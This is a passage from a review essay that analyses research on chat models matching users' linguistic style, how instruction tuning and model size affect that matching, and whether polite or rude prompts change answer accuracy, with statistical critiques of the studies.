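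Length can also make messages appear coordinated when they aren't. If long messages tend to get long replies, a message with an article in it will more often get a reply with an article in it, because both are longer. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, tested this on US Supreme Court hearings and discussions between Wikipedia editors. They used a related measure, how much information a feature of one message gives about the same feature in the reply, and calculated it with and without controlling for reply length.

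Controlling for length made most of the coordination disappear. When lawyers replied to judges, measured coordination fell by a factor of 6.7 for impersonal pronouns, 4.8 for articles and 5.3 for auxiliary verbs. When judges replied to lawyers, it fell to practically zero for five of the eight word classes. Earlier researchers reported that lawyers adapt to judges more than judges adapt to lawyers, but most of that difference disappeared too. Some coordination survived, and in at least one of the collections it depended on the particular message, not just the conversation. The same analysis would be useful for ChatGPT, whose replies are far longer than any in these human conversations.

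### Do shared nouns show anything about style?

The noun score of .442 is the most striking number in Blevins's study, but also the easiest to explain without style matching. The 100 English nouns include "code", "function", "error", "file" and "character". If someone asks why a function returns an error, a useful answer will usually contain both words. Blevins tried to limit the list to nouns that involve a choice of wording by keeping only those with at least one synonym in WordNet, a large dictionary of related words. But a dictionary synonym is not always a natural substitute in conversation. For example, calling a function a "routine" just to avoid repeating the user's word would cause confusion.

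The Ubuntu helpers partly test this objection. They also answer technical questions, but they scored only .103, about the same as the people they were helping. If answering questions were enough to produce a score like ChatGPT's, the helpers should have scored much higher.

But the helpers write short chat messages. Blevins's English sample from WildChat contains about ten times as many tokens as the Ubuntu sample, for the same number of conversations and exchanges. Suppose that few messages mention errors, and that anyone replying uses the word "error" in 10% of sentences if the message mentions one and in 0.2% if it doesn't. A one-sentence reply then gives a coordination score of about .10, and a ten-sentence reply gives about .63. The long reply scores six times as high, even though its writer is no more inclined to repeat the user's word. These numbers are invented, but they show that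 length could account for the entire gap between ChatGPT and the Ubuntu helpers.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee checked whether a shared subject could explain the coordination in film scripts by comparing each message with a slightly later reply as well as with the next one. Both replies are probably on the same subject, so if the subject alone explained the coordination, the score should have stayed about the same. It fell for every class of function word, sometimes sharply. A similar test would help interpret ChatGPT's noun score. If the score hardly fell, that would suggest it mostly reflects the conversation's subject. Until someone runs that test, the noun score is better evidence that ChatGPT stays on topic than that it copies its users' style.

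### GPT-4o and the random user

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, avoided some of these problems by comparing each GPT-4o reply with both the user's preceding message and a random user's message from a different conversation. They used 1,319 English conversations from a newer release of WildChat, each with at least five exchanges. They measured similarity using the rates of ten classes of function words in each message.

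If GPT-4o wrote in the same style for everyone, its replies would be as similar to a stranger's messages as to the user's own, and the difference would be zero. It was in fact .068, on a scale where 1 means that two messages use the ten classes in identical proportions. For users, the equivalent difference was .037. (The .068 matches Blevins's figure for function words only by coincidence, since the scales are different.)

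This is the best evidence so far that a chat model's function words depend on its user's. The measure uses rates, so a long reply doesn't score highly just because it contains a bit of every kind of function word, and it subtracts the similarity that any user and any reply would share. But the effect is modest, and in the WildChat data, the similarity between messages from different conversations was already around .55.

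Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. A user and GPT-4o are discussing the same thing, while the random messages could be about anything, and people use different function words when they write about code than when they write about personal problems. The difference was largest for prepositions and articles, which Chen and colleagues regard as more closely tied to topic than pronouns are. On the users' side, it was .055 in conversations about coding and .018 in the mixed group that included casual chat and role-play. A random message on the same topic would be a better comparison.

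The study doesn't establish over-matching either. Chen and colleagues also analysed 500 telephone conversations between strangers, and found that people's function words were less similar to their partner's than to a random speaker's, by .031. But people on the telephone take short turns, and often one tells a story while the other says little more than "uh-huh". Chen and colleagues say a fair comparison would need written conversations between people.

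### Matching does not build up

The evidence mostly suggests that models don't need several messages to learn a user's style. When Durandard and colleagues calculated LSM separately for each exchange in WildChat, it fell from the first exchange to the second and then stayed level. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o. Its first reply was .171 more similar to its own user's message than to a stranger's, but from the second reply onwards the difference stayed near .068. They suggest that the model responds strongly to the opening message, and that some users' custom instructions, which the log doesn't record, may have added to the effect. Another possible reason is that the opening message often contains the full request, while later ones can be as short as "make it funnier".

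Blevins's results are mixed but show no general increase. The 32 trend lines cover function words and nouns, for both users and ChatGPT, in eight languages. Ten were statistically significant, some rising and others falling.

Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, instead report that style matching increases as a conversation goes on. They analysed conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their main evidence is that 58 of 98 word categories "converged", but they counted a category as converging if its similarity grew faster than the average for all categories. Some categories will always be above the average, even if similarity is falling overall, so this count can't show that matching increases.

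In the GPT-4o conversations, it was the users who changed gradually. Their use of "I" and "you" moved closer to the model's over the first ten exchanges. The effect was small and appeared mainly in the mixed group of conversations, not in those about coding.

### Which models and users the logs cover

These results describe older models. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the original WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and most are with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The newer release runs to July 2025, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for 90% of it. The newer release also has large, irregular spikes of activity that don't look like conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the part before September 2024 to avoid most of these spikes.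 The newest version of GPT-4o that Chen and colleagues included is from November 2024.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract from August 2026, covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. The two sides converged in meaning in about 77% of cases but diverged in linguistic style in about 57%. The abstract doesn't name the models or explain the measures in detail, but its result fits the pattern in WildChat, where matching is strongest on the words that carry the topic.

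The logs also leave out many of the users who would be most informative about rudeness. Durandard and colleagues used a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations, and the public version of the newer release omits 1.54 million of them. Measuring function words also barely detects insults. The results therefore apply to fairly civil users, and other kinds of experiment are needed to find out how a chat model responds to an abusive one.

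## What instruction tuning and model size do to style matching

The WildChat results come from finished chat models, so they can't show whether ChatGPT learned to match its users during pretraining or afterwards. Blevins lists this among the study's limitations. To find out, researchers need to compare the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. OpenAI keeps its pretrained models private, but Google and Meta have released both versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

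### Sixteen models in the same conversations

Blevins and colleagues tested Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion, each in both versions. They used 707 conversations from DailyDialog, 1,000 from film scripts and 1,000 interviews from the US radio network NPR. Each model read the first five turns of a conversation and then wrote one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on, while the other speaker's lines stayed unchanged. In one example, a guest has ordered breakfast and the other speaker asks when to bring it. In the original dialogue, the guest answers "About seven thirty", and a small Llama model answered "At 7:30 AM."

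The researchers compared each model's reply with the turn just before it on length, function words (using LSM), share of new words, and overlap in proper nouns. They scored the human speaker's original reply and a random line from the same collection in the same way. Sixteen models and three collections give 48 tests for each measure. The table shows how often the model's reply matched the preceding turn significantly more than the human reply did, and how often it matched significantly more than the random line did.

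| Measure | More than a random line | More than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.25% | 62.5% |
| Few new words | 85.42% | 79.2% |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Function words | 91.67% (average of all classes) | 10.4% to 56.25%, depending on the class |

A random line is on a different subject, so beating it on proper nouns is easy. Beating it on function words is harder, and the human replies often failed to do so. In the film scripts, they beat the random lines on only one of the nine classes. The length figures are less reliable than the rest. For each of the sixteen models, the published length scores for NPR and the film scripts are identical to five decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

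The next table averages the published scores over the eight pretrained and the eight tuned models.

| Measure and collection | Random line | Human | Pretrained models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (LSM), DailyDialog | 50.5% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| Function words (LSM), films | 52.3% | 53.2% | 58.6% | 52.2% |
| Function words (LSM), NPR | 48.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
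| New words, DailyDialog | 78.9% | 75.7% | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| New words, films | 79.0% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| New words, NPR | 58.9% | 58.6% | 49.6% | 63.0% |
| Proper-noun overlap, DailyDialog | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Proper-noun overlap, films | 0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Proper-noun overlap, NPR | 1.0% | 25.8% | 12.1% | 20.3% |

Tuned models generally match style less than their pretrained versions do. In all three collections, every tuned model used a larger share of new words. In DailyDialog and the films, every tuned model also scored lower on function words, which brought the average close to the human level. But in the NPR interviews, seven of the eight tuned models scored higher on function words, by less than one percentage point.

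Proper nouns show the opposite pattern. Every tuned model repeated more of them than its pretrained version did, in every collection. Blevins and colleagues call this over-matching, which fits DailyDialog and the films, where the tuned models repeated names far more than people did. In the NPR interviews, people repeated names even more often than the tuned models, so the extra repetition made the models more like people. Repeating a name may also just mean staying on topic, as with the nouns in WildChat.

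The setting differs from an ordinary chat in ways that could affect all of these scores. The researchers cut off replies at 40 tokens, or about 30 words, while turns in the NPR interviews average 48 words. A tuned model that would normally write three paragraphs could not do so. None of the conversations is spontaneous, and none has a user asking a chatbot for help. The models also continued a part that someone else had begun, and their first replies, like the human replies, tended to resemble that speaker's earlier turns more than the other speaker's. A chat model answering a user's first message has no earlier turns of its own to imitate.

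### Matching less by using a word more

A lower LSM score doesn't necessarily mean that a model responds less to the other speaker's style. Blevins and colleagues found that the largest tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47.0% of its replies, and more than its own pretrained version in 59.1%. In one exchange with a shop assistant, the pretrained model replied "Thank you" and the tuned one replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The shop assistant's line had no conjunction, so the "and" lowered the tuned model's score.

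Some of the pretrained models' high scores have the opposite cause. The largest pretrained Llama model used quantifiers less often than people did, and the gap was about the same whether or not the previous turn contained one. Two messages that both lack a class of words count as a match, and only 27% of turns contained a quantifier, so a model that rarely uses quantifiers will usually match the previous turn.

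A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 40% of a user's messages contain a conjunction, and that a message and its reply match if both contain one or neither does. Model A uses a conjunction in 20% of its replies and model B in 80%, regardless of what the user writes. Model A matches 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, and model B 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. Model A appears to match the user better, although neither model is adapting.

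The drop in function-word scores after tuning could mean that the models respond less to the other speaker, that they have acquired a default style with more conjunctions, or both. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, came closer to separating them by reanalysing the same models' DailyDialog replies for grammar. A parser broke each turn down into rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and Eberstadt counted how many of the rules in one turn reappeared in the next. All eight tuned models reused more rules than both their pretrained versions and the human speakers. In the smallest Llama model, reuse rose from 16.3% to 25.7%. This seems at first to contradict Blevins and colleagues.

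But tuned models' replies used more grammatical rules, and a reply with more rules will share more of them with any other text. The tuned replies also overlapped more with unrelated lines. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of different rules, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given rule were about 40% lower than for a pretrained one. In the same comparison, the pretrained models' odds were two to two and a half times those of the human speakers. Five of the tuned models were somewhat above the human level, and the other three were indistinguishable from it.

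This comparison supports the claim that tuning weakens copying itself better than the LSM scores do, at least for grammar. Eberstadt warns that reply length is part of what the model produces, so holding it constant gives a descriptive result rather than a causal estimate. The comparison also has the original experiment's 40-token limit.

Eberstadt also measured how close each reply was in meaning to the previous turn. The tuned version scored higher in all eight pairs, while similarity in vocabulary rose in four pairs and fell in the other four. This agrees with the proper-noun result. Compared with pretrained models, tuned models seem to follow the other speaker's topic more closely and their phrasing less closely.

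### The default style of tuned models

Longer texts provide much stronger evidence that tuning gives models a default style. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts, including podcasts, blogs, news, fiction and academic papers. They gave each model about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with the human author's next 500 words, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

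The tuned models wrote dense prose full of nouns, whatever the sample was like. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Humans used certain obscenities more than a hundred times as often as the tuned models did. The pretrained Llama models used most features at close to human rates, so the tuned Llama models' default style can't simply come from their pretraining text.

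These models had both a sample of the style and an instruction to match it, which is more than a chat model gets from a casually worded question. The pretrained models also had an advantage in this test because they were trained to continue text.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found the same pattern on social media. They asked nine models to reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, and trained a classifier to tell the replies from real ones. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model, but it was least accurate on models without instruction tuning. A reply's toxicity was among the most useful clues for nearly all the models on all three sites. Tone is therefore one of the things that models imitate poorly, even when asked to write like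 a particular person.

Models' default style also shows when they edit a user's own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked for minimal edits to essays still removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and added 40% to 87% more adjectives. People revising essays changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning, according to a summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

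### Which styles a tuned model still matches

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how far tuned models still adjust around their default style by sending models the same requests in different styles at each stage of training. Native speakers wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in several other varieties, including British and African American English. The researchers also wrote formal and informal versions. They ignored any part of a reply that repeated the request, then divided the difference between the replies to two versions of a request by the difference between the versions themselves. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests, and 0 means the user's style made no difference.

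This design avoids the problem with conjunctions, because a habit that appears in both replies cancels out. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the score for British spelling was 0.171 after pretraining, 0.120 after training on example replies, and 0.058 after training on preferences. It was 0.060 after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. For informal style, with the requests formatted as a chat, the score fell from 0.413 after pretraining to 0.009 after preference training.

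Formal requests were the exception and continued to get more formal replies at every stage, with a score of 0.141 after preference training. A tuned model may therefore become more formal with a formal user but barely more casual with a casual one. The pretrained OLMo 2 7B barely matched African American English (0.022), and matching was near zero after tuning.

The models could still write in these styles. When the researchers asked the tuned OLMo 2 7B to reply in the user's variety, it used features of African American English at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies. Tuning had changed the model's default style much more than its ability to write in the user's variety.

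Kou and colleagues also found that matching of informal style fell between the pretrained and final versions in all twelve of the other model families they checked, and matching of British spelling fell in nine. The five deployed chatbots they tested scored at most 0.053 for informal style, 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling, and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The Pidgin scores were well above those of the open models. Perhaps the chatbots treat Pidgin as a language the user has chosen, but casual English as something to tidy up.

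These results don't contradict the over-matching that Blevins found in ChatGPT, because Blevins counted function words and nouns, not spelling, dialect or informality.

### Do larger models match less?

Blevins and colleagues write in the abstract of their sixteen-model study that larger models converge less than smaller ones, but in the body of the paper they call the shift slight and not statistically significant. They calculated 24 correlations between model size and matching, one for each combination of measure, collection and type of training, and none was significant. The strongest was −0.563. Each calculation included only eight models, so a correlation would have to be beyond about 0.7 in either direction to be significant, and the test could have missed a moderate trend.

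In the individual scores, any trend with size seems to depend on the model family. In DailyDialog, the function-word scores of the tuned Gemma models fell from 57.0% at 1 billion parameters to 49.3% at 27 billion. The scores of the tuned Llama models stayed between 52.8% and 55.3%, and in the film scripts the larger Llama models scored higher than the smallest one. The largest tuned Gemma model also overused conjunctions, so its low score may reflect a stronger default style.

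Other studies don't show a clear effect of size either. Durandard and colleagues found slightly lower LSM for larger models in a family, but Eberstadt found no consistent trend in grammar. Reinhart and colleagues found that the larger and smaller versions of a model wrote so similarly that a classifier often confused them. Pagan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no better than the small ones at passing for human.

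The argument about prediction suggests that larger pretrained models should follow the prompt's style more closely, as the Gopher models did with toxicity. The OLMo 2 results slightly support this. Before tuning, the score for British spelling rose from 0.166 at 1 billion parameters to 0.196 at 32 billion. After preference training, the scores for the four sizes were 0.059, 0.058, 0.045 and 0.091, so they did not rise or fall steadily with size. For function words, the pretrained Gemma and Llama models barely differed by size. A modern model with 1 billion parameters may already use most of the information that function words give about the text to come, leaving little for a larger model to gain.

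In these studies, all the models compared in both pretrained and tuned versions have 70 billion parameters or fewer. The five deployed chatbots are the closest thing to a test of stronger models, but nobody outside the companies can measure how tuning changed them without access to their pretrained versions.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, tested GPT-4o against a human standard, though the model is now more than two years old. They created 17 GPT-4o agents, each with its own style instructions, such as "poetic and evocative" or "hesitant and unsure". Pairs of agents talked about what makes a day a good day, which produced 124 usable conversations. For grammar rules that one agent used in the second half of a conversation, the researchers checked whether its partner had used the same rule in the first half.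 They then made the same check against an agent from an unrelated conversation.

At average rule frequency, the odds of finding the rule were about 22% higher for the actual partner, compared with about 26% in 650 telephone conversations between people. So GPT-4o adapted its grammar to its partner about as much as people do. If the agents had only been reverting to GPT-4o's default style, they would have become more like all the other agents, not just their partners.

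Kandra and colleagues' second experiment is less convincing. In 506 usable conversations between the same two agents, the agents' grammar grew more alike throughout, and fastest near the start. The researchers interpret this as gradual adaptation, but both agents may instead have drifted back towards GPT-4o's usual style, as the sarcastic and cold personas described earlier drifted towards their own models' usual style. Two copies of GPT-4o that both did this would also become more alike. Pairing GPT-4o with a partner whose text stayed fixed would show how much of the change is adaptation.

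### Asking InstructGPT for politeness and abuse

Tuned models resist some style requests, but tuning can also make requests for a particular tone more effective. Ouyang and colleagues showed this in 2022 when they tested InstructGPT on 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which DeepMind had used with Gopher. They chose openings from the whole range of toxicity and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Some openings came with no instruction, while others came with an instruction to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner" or to use "maximally biased and offensive language".

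The average toxicity scores for the largest models, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Instruction | GPT-3 (pretrained) | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, tuning made no difference, and both models tended to continue toxic openings with toxic text. Asking for respectful language had no effect on GPT-3's toxicity score but lowered InstructGPT's. Asking for offensive language raised InstructGPT's score about three times as much as GPT-3's, and InstructGPT then wrote very toxic text even after harmless openings. Human raters agreed with the automatic scores when they compared the models with the respectful instruction and with no instruction.

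This early version of RLHF had therefore made the model better at following instructions about tone, but no more polite by default. The contractors had rated replies to customers' requests, which were mostly for things like stories, summaries and answers. The start of a sentence, given without an instruction, contains no request, except perhaps to continue in the same way, so it is not surprising that InstructGPT treated it much as GPT-3 did. For the same reason, the test can't show how InstructGPT would have answered a user who insulted it while asking for help.

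## Does rude or polite wording change how often the answer is right?

Correctness is easier to measure than style, because a researcher can put different sentences in front of the same question and count the right answers. News headlines still contradict each other. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported for Fortune on Dobariya and Kumar's 50-question experiment. In *Stop swearing at ChatGPT*, Caddy (2026) wrote for TechRadar that rudeness could be making the answers worse, based on a correlation in chat logs. Neither result is good evidence for its headline. In the largest of the experiments below, tone changed accuracy by no more than about three percentage points, and for one of the three models it may not have mattered at all.

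### Eight levels of politeness

Much of this research follows *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested models in English, Chinese and Japanese. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers wrote eight prompts, from level 1 (the rudest) to level 8 (the politest). The rudest included "Answer this question you scumbag!" They concluded that impolite prompts often lead to poor performance and that very polite ones don't reliably help. The best level of politeness differed between languages.

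Dobariya and Kumar summarise the figures for three of the models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B gave more wrong answers after very rude prompts. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, scored 76.47% at the rudest level and 75.82% at the politest, a difference of less than one point. Its lowest score (73.86%) and highest score (79.09%) were more than five points apart, but came at neighbouring levels, 3 and 4. If politeness were the cause of these differences, neighbouring levels should have had similar scores, so some other difference between the prompts probably mattered more.

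Dobariya and Kumar also point out that the older models look fairly steady if we ignore the rudest level. GPT-3.5 then ranges from 57.14% to 60.02%, and Llama 2 70B from 49.02% to 55.26%. This is evidence that mild differences in courtesy had little consistent effect on these models. But the rudest level is the one with real abuse, so leaving it out removes the most relevant result.

### Fifty questions for GPT-4o

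Dobariya and Kumar used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 four-option questions in mathematics, science and history, and the answer key. One question asks how much money Jake started with if he gives half to his brother, spends $5 and has $10 left. They instructed GPT-4o to reply with only the letter of the right answer, with no explanation.

The neutral version had no prefix to set the tone. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one might begin "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered the whole set of questions ten times in each tone. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of questions.

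| Tone | Average accuracy | Average number right out of 50 | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 40.4 | 40 to 41 |
| Polite | 81.4% | 40.7 | 40 to 41 |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 41.1 | 41 to 42 |
| Rude | 82.8% | 41.4 | 41 to 42 |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 42.4 | 41 to 43 |

The scores rise steadily with rudeness, and Dobariya and Kumar found statistically significant differences between eight of the ten pairs of tones. But those tests compared the ten runs, which all used the same 50 questions. They show that GPT-4o would probably get a similar result if it answered them again, but not that rudeness would help with other questions.

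The prefixes also differed in more than tone. One of the rude ones, "Try to focus and try to answer this question", is condescending but also asks for effort. If it made answers more accurate, the reason may be the request for effort rather than the rudeness.

### How much chance there is in fifty questions

Suppose that a model would get 83% of all questions of a certain kind right. A researcher who picks 50 of them at random may happen to pick easier or harder ones. The standard error measures how far the score typically strays from the true figure for this reason. For a proportion p and n questions, it is:

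standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 83% on 50 questions has a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17 / 50) = 0.053, or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%. Asking the same 50 questions more times doesn't narrow this interval.

This calculation slightly overstates the role of luck, because GPT-4o answered the same questions in every tone. A hard question lowers all five scores, so some of the luck cancels out when we compare them. A better test uses only the questions whose answers changed between tones.

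GPT-4o's scores hardly varied between runs, so under any one tone it must have been consistently right or consistently wrong on nearly every question. The gap between very polite and very rude is two questions. Perhaps two answers changed from wrong to right and none changed back, or perhaps six improved and four got worse. If tone made no difference overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so two changes would go the same way half the time. Even if every change were an improvement, the result would need six changes to be significant at the usual 5% level, since the chance of six all going the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%. Six questions out of 50 is a gap of 12 points, three times the one Dobariya and Kumar found.

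Detecting a real four-point effect takes many more questions. Suppose rude wording changes 7% of a model's answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong. A study would need about 480 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The 570-question study in the introduction was large enough by this estimate, and GPT-4o's scores there for polite and rude wording differed by only about a third of a percentage point.

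### A larger test with the same prefixes

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* reused Dobariya and Kumar's very polite and very rude prefixes and their instruction to reply with only a letter. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from a standard benchmark, with 431 on anatomy, astronomy and biology and 1,015 on US history, philosophy and law. Unlike Dobariya and Kumar, they calculated their confidence intervals from the variation between questions, so the intervals give some indication of how the results would carry over to new questions.

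Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons, better in five and the same in four. Each comparison set very rude prompts against either neutral or very polite ones, for one model and one subject. The comparisons overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 36 independent ones would be. If a model does badly on the very rude version of the law questions, for example, that score will tend to be lower than both its neutral and its very polite scores.

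The researchers ran 54 tests, including comparisons between very polite and neutral prompts, and found only four significant differences. Chance alone would produce two or three. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each scored about three points lower in philosophy after very rude prompts than after neutral ones, and Llama scored about two points lower in law. GPT-4o mini also scored about two points lower in philosophy after very polite prompts than after neutral ones.

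The researchers conclude that the effects mostly fade when they combine subjects. But they stopped at two groups, one for the sciences and one for the humanities. Combining the published figures for both groups, weighted by the number of questions, gives these approximate differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Neutral minus very rude | Very polite minus very rude |
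|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.1) | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.1 (−1.0 to 0.9) | 0.6 (−0.3 to 1.5) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6 (0.6 to 2.6) | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.1) |

On the full set of questions, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout did significantly worse after very rude prompts than after neutral ones, though only by one or two questions in a hundred. These average drops are smaller than the three-point gaps in philosophy, but they are based on far more questions. The results rule out anything like a four-point benefit from rudeness for these three models. They don't directly contradict the GPT-4o result, because GPT-4o is a larger model and answered different questions.

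Part of the loss in accuracy could come from adding any irrelevant sentence, not from the insult. The neutral prompt contains only the question, while the very rude prompt adds a sentence that is itself a question. The very polite prompt also adds a sentence, and for GPT-4o mini and Llama, accuracy differs less between the very polite and very rude prompts than between the neutral and very rude ones. A test of rudeness would need many different rude sentences, along with civil ones of the same length and form.

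The paper's figures contain some errors. Its results for GPT-4o mini in anatomy imply that very polite prompts did half a point worse than neutral ones, but the paper also lists them as a quarter of a point better. The paper describes ten runs per question, but with 135 questions, scores could then differ only in steps of 0.074 points. A quarter of a point isn't a multiple of that, though it does fit three runs. These problems hardly affect the combined results, where the number of questions matters much more than the number of runs, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

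A loss of one or two points is much smaller than the effect of flawed code in a prompt. When Sun and colleagues put unsafe code elsewhere in a project, their coding agents' success rate fell by 35.4 points on average. The agents could copy the unsafe code into their answers, but an insult contains nothing to copy into the answer to a biology question. It could lower accuracy only by distracting the model or by making it more likely to predict a careless answer.

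### Large effects that cancel

Wording can affect how often a model answers a particular question correctly, even when the average effect is close to zero. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times in each wording. One version began with "Please" and another with "I order you". The polite version did much better on some questions, and the command did much better on others. These differences largely cancelled out, so neither wording had a clear overall advantage.

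With 100 runs of each version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points on a given question, so large gaps on single questions can be real. A user who finds that "please" fixed a particular answer may be right, but that is not a good reason to expect it to help with the next question.

*Prompting Science Report 3* (2025) tested threats and offers of money, partly because Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said models tend to do better when people threaten them. Threats and offers of money generally had no significant effect on overall accuracy. They changed the results on some questions, but the researchers could not tell in advance which questions a given prompt would help.

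This pattern could also explain the result with 50 questions. Suppose a rude prefix raises accuracy by 40 points on 10% of all questions, lowers it by 40 points on another 10%, and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is zero. But a random set of 50 questions will usually contain slightly unequal numbers of questions that the prefix helps and hurts, and about 15% of such sets will show a gap of at least four points in either direction. Running the same set again will give the same gap, because the effect on each question is real, but the gap won't hold for questions in general.

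### Tone, formatting and scoring

Changes with no social meaning can affect accuracy far more than tone does. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt. Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to format.

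The 76 points are the most extreme case from a search through many formats and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable to an average effect of tone. But if a colon or a line break can change a score, testing one sentence per tone is not enough, because a difference in scores between "Would you be so kind" and "You poor creature" may have nothing to do with kindness. Dobariya and Kumar similarly suggest that accuracy could depend on a prompt's length or on how predictable its wording is to the model, and that the emotional content may not matter.

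Some of this sensitivity may also come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring methods cause much of the apparent effect of prompts. Some of these methods accept an answer only in a fixed form, while others compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of scoring a written reply. When they had another language model judge whether a reply meant the same as the correct answer, the differences between prompts shrank considerably.

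A rigid scoring program could easily make tone appear to affect accuracy. Suppose a model answers a neutral question with "B" and a very polite one with "Of course! The answer is B." A program that reads only the first letter would mark the second answer wrong, although only the style has changed. Two such mistakes in 50 questions would produce a gap of four percentage points. The politeness experiments asked for a single letter, which makes this less likely, but a model that followed that instruction slightly less often in one tone would still score lower in that tone. To rule this out, researchers can report how many replies the program couldn't read in each tone.

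### Quality scores without right answers

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, used a set of prompts called PLUM to collect 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. It is the broadest study of politeness described here, but it didn't measure correctness. The prompts ask for explanations of subjects such as quantum entanglement, and the researchers averaged eight automatic scores for each reply.

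None of the eight measures compares the reply with a known answer. They check, for example, whether sentences are grammatical, whether consecutive sentences are similar in meaning, and whether words and sentences are short enough to read easily. A fluent explanation that gets the physics wrong could score well on all of these.

The researchers sent five kinds of prompt in each of three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after a polite conversation and after a rude one. The next table shows the published scores averaged over the five models. Higher scores mean better quality.

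| Kind of prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly ("Could you please help me understand…") | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but…") | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Blunt ("Seriously? You don't already know…") | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending ("You probably do not even understand…") | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Plain command ("Explain quantum entanglement.") | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

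In English, friendly and deferential prompts scored slightly lower than rude ones, and plain commands did best. Deferential prompts did best in Hindi and blunt ones in Spanish. Mehta and colleagues attribute these differences to the conventions of each language, such as a preference for indirectness in Hindi. That is possible, but results also differ between models within the same language. In English, Llama 3 had its highest score with blunt prompts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had its lowest.

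According to the study's abstract, polite prompts improve quality by up to 11%. That figure appears to come from comparing conversation histories. In English, Llama 3 averaged 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, so the polite score was 10.6% higher. The figure doesn't mean that adding "please" to a question makes the answer 11% better.

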